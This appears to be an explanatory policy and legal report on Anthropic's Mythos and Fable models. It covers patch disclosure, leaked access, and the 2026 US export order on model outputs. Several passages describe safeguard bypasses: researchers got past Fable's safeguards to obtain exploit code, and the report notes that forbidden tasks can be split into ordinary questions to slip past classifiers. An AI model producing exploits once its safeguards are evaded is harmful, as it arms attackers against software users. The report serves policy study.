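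Now suppose the maintainers keep the flaw secret. If attackers find it anyway and use it for 45 days before anyone notices, the million computers are exposed for a total of 45 million computer-days. The maintainers then have to publish the patch, which adds another 5 million. If q is the chance that attackers find the flaw independently, the expected exposure from secrecy is 50q million computer-days, so publishing is safer if q is above 10%.

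Slow updates change this a great deal. If a tenth of the computers are hospital devices that take a year to update, publishing exposes about 41 million computer-days. Keeping quiet exposes 86q million computer-days, so publishing is safer only if q exceeds about 48%.

These figures are invented, and they count every exposed computer-day as equally harmful. An attacker might use a secret flaw against a few valuable targets, while a public patch might lead to attacks on thousands of ordinary ones. But q is likely to rise as more attackers get capable models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Publishing makes sense for browsers and other software that updates quickly. Maintainers of hospital devices also need protection that doesn't depend on the patch, such as keeping the devices off the open internet.

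### One flaw or the skill of finding flaws

A patch leaks one finding, which becomes less useful to attackers as people install the patch. The finding helps attackers target other programs only if those programs contain the same mistake. When many programs share a mistake, Anthropic's new policy is to warn all the affected maintainers before publishing the pattern.

Many patches could become training material, since each pairs flawed code with corrected code. The 629 patches are far fewer than the 5,000 answers in the chemistry experiment, and programmers have published security fixes for decades. Patches also leave out most of what Mythos did to find the flaws, including the places it searched without success, so a model trained on them would probably learn less about finding flaws than one trained on full reports.

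Partners may now share tools and best practices, which are closer to the skill itself than patches are. By May, Anthropic was giving qualifying security teams some of the tools it and its partners had used with Mythos, including software that divides the search among several agents and sorts the results. Anthropic wants these tools to help people get better results from public models, so they may transfer some of Project Glasswing's advantage without access to Mythos or training on its outputs. A copied tool would also keep working after developers had patched every flaw it had found.

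### Reports of unauthorised access

Someone who gains access to Mythos itself doesn't need the patches. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used this person's access and guessed where the model was, using information stolen earlier from another company.

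AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic confirming that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The statement didn't confirm who the users were or what they had done. The group had supported its claim of access with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so some access seems very likely. The claim that the group hadn't used Mythos for cybersecurity came from a single unnamed person.

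A second report is much less certain. In June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the government suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear who the group was or how it had got in. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the export limits. *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) repeated the claim from Albergotti's report and treated it as unconfirmed.

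The April access reportedly came through Anthropic's own contractors, so stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners wouldn't have prevented it. Adding partners also adds risk. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the first 40 companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". If 4,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them did.

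### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards block security work that could help attackers as well as defenders, and they send some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* also describes the later pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, as identical models with more permissive safeguards on Mythos.

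When the safeguards redirect a request, the weaker model answers it, so the answer reveals nothing restricted. But the safeguards can miss requests they should redirect, especially if someone splits a forbidden task into ordinary programming questions. If the safeguards are too cautious, programmers with ordinary questions get worse answers.

The split makes the leak from patches harder to estimate. In June's tests, the public models were weaker than Mythos even without their safeguards. Fable is in the same class as Mythos, so an attacker who reliably got past its safeguards could exploit a share of patches closer to 41% than 5%. Someone had warned that this was possible before the government issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models three days after their release.

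Anthropic has since made Mythos available to more people. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into a larger verification programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply to join. Its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. If the new model used the same number of tokens, and the June costs reflected the Preview prices, the eight Windows exploits would now cost an approved user about $5,000 instead of $15,700.

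## The June 2026 export order and the law on model outputs

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals. The department relied on export law, which developed to control goods, software and technical documents that cross a border. Lawyers disagree about whether an answer from a model on an American server is an export.

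### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick three days after it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. Commerce has often sent private letters like this to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

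Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

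*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a much more serious account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The evidence behind his account isn't public. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed Fable but left the same findings available from other models.

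Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

The security company Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed that some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* suggests that the order probably didn't cover the older versions. Commerce had therefore restricted two named models but not a third that could also write exploits. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, which would apply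 to any company's model.

Accounts differ on whether ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ever had access. Heise reports that it lost access, while Outlook Business's *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* lists the agency among invited organisations that never gained access.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and government agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable was available again the next day.

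By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back, and Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so.

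### Nationality at the far end of a product

A request to a model doesn't show the sender's nationality. An IP address suggests where someone is but not their nationality, since a Canadian student in Boston may share one with an American flatmate. Checking passports would also give wrong results, because a French citizen with a green card isn't a foreign person under these rules, and an American in Paris is at a foreign destination. Anthropic would have needed every user's location and immigration status.

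Products built on the model make this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may also have to control API calls, internal tools and agents that pass requests to a restricted model, including indirect use by foreign employees. Suppose the code scanner firm is an American company with an entirely American staff, and Anthropic checks them all and finds no problem. If the order covers indirect use, the status of whoever uploaded the code still matters, and only the firm can find out who that is. The firm would have to check the status of all 2,000 customers, and any customer that is a web agency scanning sites for its own clients would have to check those clients.

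Employers can at least apply such a rule to their own staff. JPMorgan Chase, for example, cut off its Hong Kong employees' access to Anthropic's models, according to Heise.

The exemption of 26 June avoided part of the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. The wording quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) covers the listed organisations and their foreign employees, but doesn't mention their customers. A listed security company could therefore let a German engineer on its staff use Mythos 5, but it's less clear whether it could sell a report from Mythos 5 to a customer in Germany.

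### When information counts as an export

American export law has long applied to information. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict technical data about weapons and other defence articles. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology with military uses, and define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Both sets of rules classify information by its subject, so a guidance system's design is controlled whether an engineer or a model produced it.

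Models can already produce such information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four American developers. When asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information that probably counted as controlled technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers didn't build anything to check that the information was correct.

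Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States legally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The same document might therefore need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia.

Published information is exempt. The EAR defines it as information available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. A security patch on a public website would normally qualify, even if readers can work out the flaw from it. A model's answer to one customer isn't published just because anyone can use the model. Just Security adds that a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published.

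Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Fable itself might qualify for the exemption for widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful insofar as the exemption depends on publication, because millions of people could use Fable but none could download it.

These rules leave open what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

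- The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and leave ordinary users alone.
- Particular answers could be technology if they help someone develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks.
- Any use of the model could count, which is how Anthropic understood the order. This has the weakest support in earlier practice.

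Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In a 2016 rule, the bureau also said that potential access to technology isn't a release of it.

Commerce could reply that access to a model is equivalent to release, because someone can train a copy on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation can transfer a useful part of a skill without reconstructing any of the original model.

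The argument about particular answers seems the strongest, but it supports a licence requirement for dangerous answers, not a ban on help with a spreadsheet. To defend the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

The process was also in dispute. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and asked whether he had followed the required interagency review. In July, the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no such review had taken place and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

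### Who exports an answer

Penalties normally fall on the exporter, which the EAR define as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. Just Security argues that a provider that both develops the model and serves it to users should count as the exporter. Treating the user as the exporter makes little sense, because the user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so a jailbreak wouldn't automatically excuse the provider.

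That argument is persuasive when someone in China types into a chatbot, but less persuasive when the output reaches a foreign customer through another company. If the American scanner firm sends a controlled finding to a customer in Canada, the firm chose the customer and wrote the report, while the provider only answered an American company. The firm therefore looks like the exporter under the EAR's definition.

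If the scanner firm is in Toronto, the provider exports the answer to Canada, and the firm re-exports it when it sells the report in Brazil. If an American customer receives the report in Ohio and emails it to a cousin in Brazil, the customer is probably the exporter.

The provider still has duties in these cases, because the EAR forbid a company to proceed with a transaction when it knows a violation is about to occur. But if access itself is the export, as the June order assumed, the provider may be responsible for people it never deals with. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes the result as a grey zone in which neither companies nor governments know where responsibility begins and ends.

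### Two rules that follow a technology abroad

Export law can already control foreign products that depend on American technology. The de minimis rule covers products that contain controlled American parts, software or technology. The foreign direct product rule covers products made with certain American technology or software, even if they contain none of it. The accounts of the June order's legal basis mention neither rule, but both show what a rule for products built on models might look like.

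Under the de minimis rule, the seller calculates

share = value of controlled American content / value of the foreign product.

A foreign product normally falls outside the EAR if its share of US content is 25% or less, or 10% or less for a few embargoed countries such as Cuba. For some sensitive items, any share brings the product under the EAR. US content counts towards the share only if sending it by itself to the same destination would need a licence.

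Suppose a Canadian company sells engineering plans for $10,000, and the plans draw on controlled American technology worth $1,800, or 18% of the price. The company can send the plans to most countries without an American licence, though it has to file a one-time report before relying on the rule for technology. It needs a licence to send them to Cuba. If it cut the American content to $900, the share would be 9%, and the plans would not be subject to the EAR even when sent to Cuba.

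This is much harder to calculate for text from a model. Suppose the Toronto scanner firm sells a report for $500, and one passage explains how to exploit a flaw. Assume for now that only this passage is controlled. Several ways of valuing it seem possible:

| Value counted as controlled | Amount | Share of the $500 report |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm paid the provider for the whole report | $4 | 0.8% |
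| The passage's share of the text, 65 tokens out of 1,300 | $25 | 5% |
| The fall in price if the firm left the passage out | $200 | 40% |

The amounts are invented, but the same report can fall on either side of both limits. The law uses fair market value, so the last row is probably closest to what it requires. Even that can fail if the flaw is in a popular web browser, because a broker might pay $100,000 for the passage alone, 200 times the price of the report that contains it.

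The controlled share may also be zero. The EAR restrict some technology for developing intrusion software, but they exclude information exchanged when reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it. A report to a shopkeeper about a flaw in their own website would probably qualify for this exclusion, but the same report sent to a thief probably wouldn't. Even if a model wrote an entire program, the program could have no controlled content if all it does is manage invoices.

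The foreign direct product rule doesn't require the arithmetic because it depends on how a product is made. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, treats it as one of the main ways American export law reaches overseas. In 2020, Commerce used a version of the rule to restrict chips that foreign factories made with American software and equipment for the Chinese company Huawei.

To apply the rule to the scanner, Commerce would have to add the model, or a category that includes it, to the technology the rule covers. The EAR define a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology, including processes and services, so every report the Toronto firm made with the model might then count as one, even a note thanking the customer for the upload. This would be another case of label creep, although Commerce normally limits each version of the rule to certain products,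 buyers or destinations.

The word "immediate" also limits the rule. If a customer trains a new model on 5,000 scanner reports, the new model is the immediate product of the customer's training software, not of the restricted model. The rule could therefore cover a thank-you note written by the restricted model but not a new model distilled from its reports. Commerce could write a broader rule, as it has for products from factories that depend on American technology, but someone would still have to prove where the training data came from.

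### Binding a customer's customers

Contracts can bind companies further down the chain, but they don't settle what counts as an export. With a flow-down clause, a provider can require the scanner firm to include conditions in its own customer contracts, such as a ban on reselling reports or training models on them. The web agency would then have to impose the same conditions on its clients.

Each contract normally binds only the companies that signed it. If one of the agency's clients trains a model on the reports, the provider usually can't sue that client unless the client's contract gives the provider a right to enforce it. The provider can close the scanner firm's account, which gives the firm a reason to watch its customers. But the firm may learn of the breach only after the client has finished training, and someone who plans to break the conditions will still accept them on a web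 form.

A flow-down clause works better on companies that have something to lose. The provider could also require the firm to record who received each report and to let an auditor inspect those records. This would make leaks easier to trace, but the firm would then have to protect a large file on its customers' weaknesses.

The June order also gave customers a reason to seek contractual commitments from their suppliers. Commerce imposed and lifted the controls in private letters to Anthropic, without notifying the businesses that depended on its models. Spencer Fane advises customers to require prompt warning of any threatened order, a plan for switching models, and compensation that increases with the length of an interruption. It also suggests that contracts state whether a stricter safeguard counts as a change to the service. A classifier that blocks more security questions could matter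 as much to the scanner firm as a shutdown.

### Legal tools against resellers

Resellers in China's grey market have already broken the providers' terms, so adding more contract clauses won't do much to stop them. Feldman and two co-authors argued in November that the US government has the tools to act against these resellers.

Export law is hard to use against foreign resellers. Commerce can put a reseller on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to send it items covered by the EAR. But the listing doesn't stop the reseller from using a hosted model if that use isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. Commerce would still need to show that the model was a controlled item. It would also have to identify the reseller to list it, and many relays have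 no identifiable operator.

Paying with stolen cards or using stolen credentials is a crime whether or not model outputs count as exports. American courts can't easily reach a suspect in Beijing, but they have jurisdiction over relay servers in the United States. Investigators could seek court orders for the hosting companies' records or seize the servers, though operators would soon replace the servers.

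Penalties for training on the conversations would face a different objection. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the US government of inconsistency because it calls training on the world's writing fair use when American companies do it, but calls training on American models' outputs an attack when Chinese companies do it. This objection has some force against a ban on training itself, but much less against prosecuting someone over stolen credentials.

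### Speech and allied users

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials". Congress has barred presidents from restricting such materials under the emergency law behind most American sanctions. The statute Commerce used has no such limit, so the "informational materials" argument is weaker here than it would be against sanctions.

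Free speech is a broader objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption case, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have reasons to regulate what the code does. On that reasoning, a court might uphold a licence requirement for working exploits, but a rule that stops a foreign student from asking Fable about history would be much harder to defend.

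The order also applied equally to adversaries and allies, including people in Canada and Germany, although its legal basis included a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A nationality check, like the providers' own country restrictions, would have stopped honest users more reliably than determined adversaries.

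Excluding allies can also leave Americans less safe. People all over the world maintain the open-source software that American companies run. If a maintainer in Berlin can't use the best tool for finding flaws, the flaws remain on American computers too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). But the government's later framework for new models was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments.
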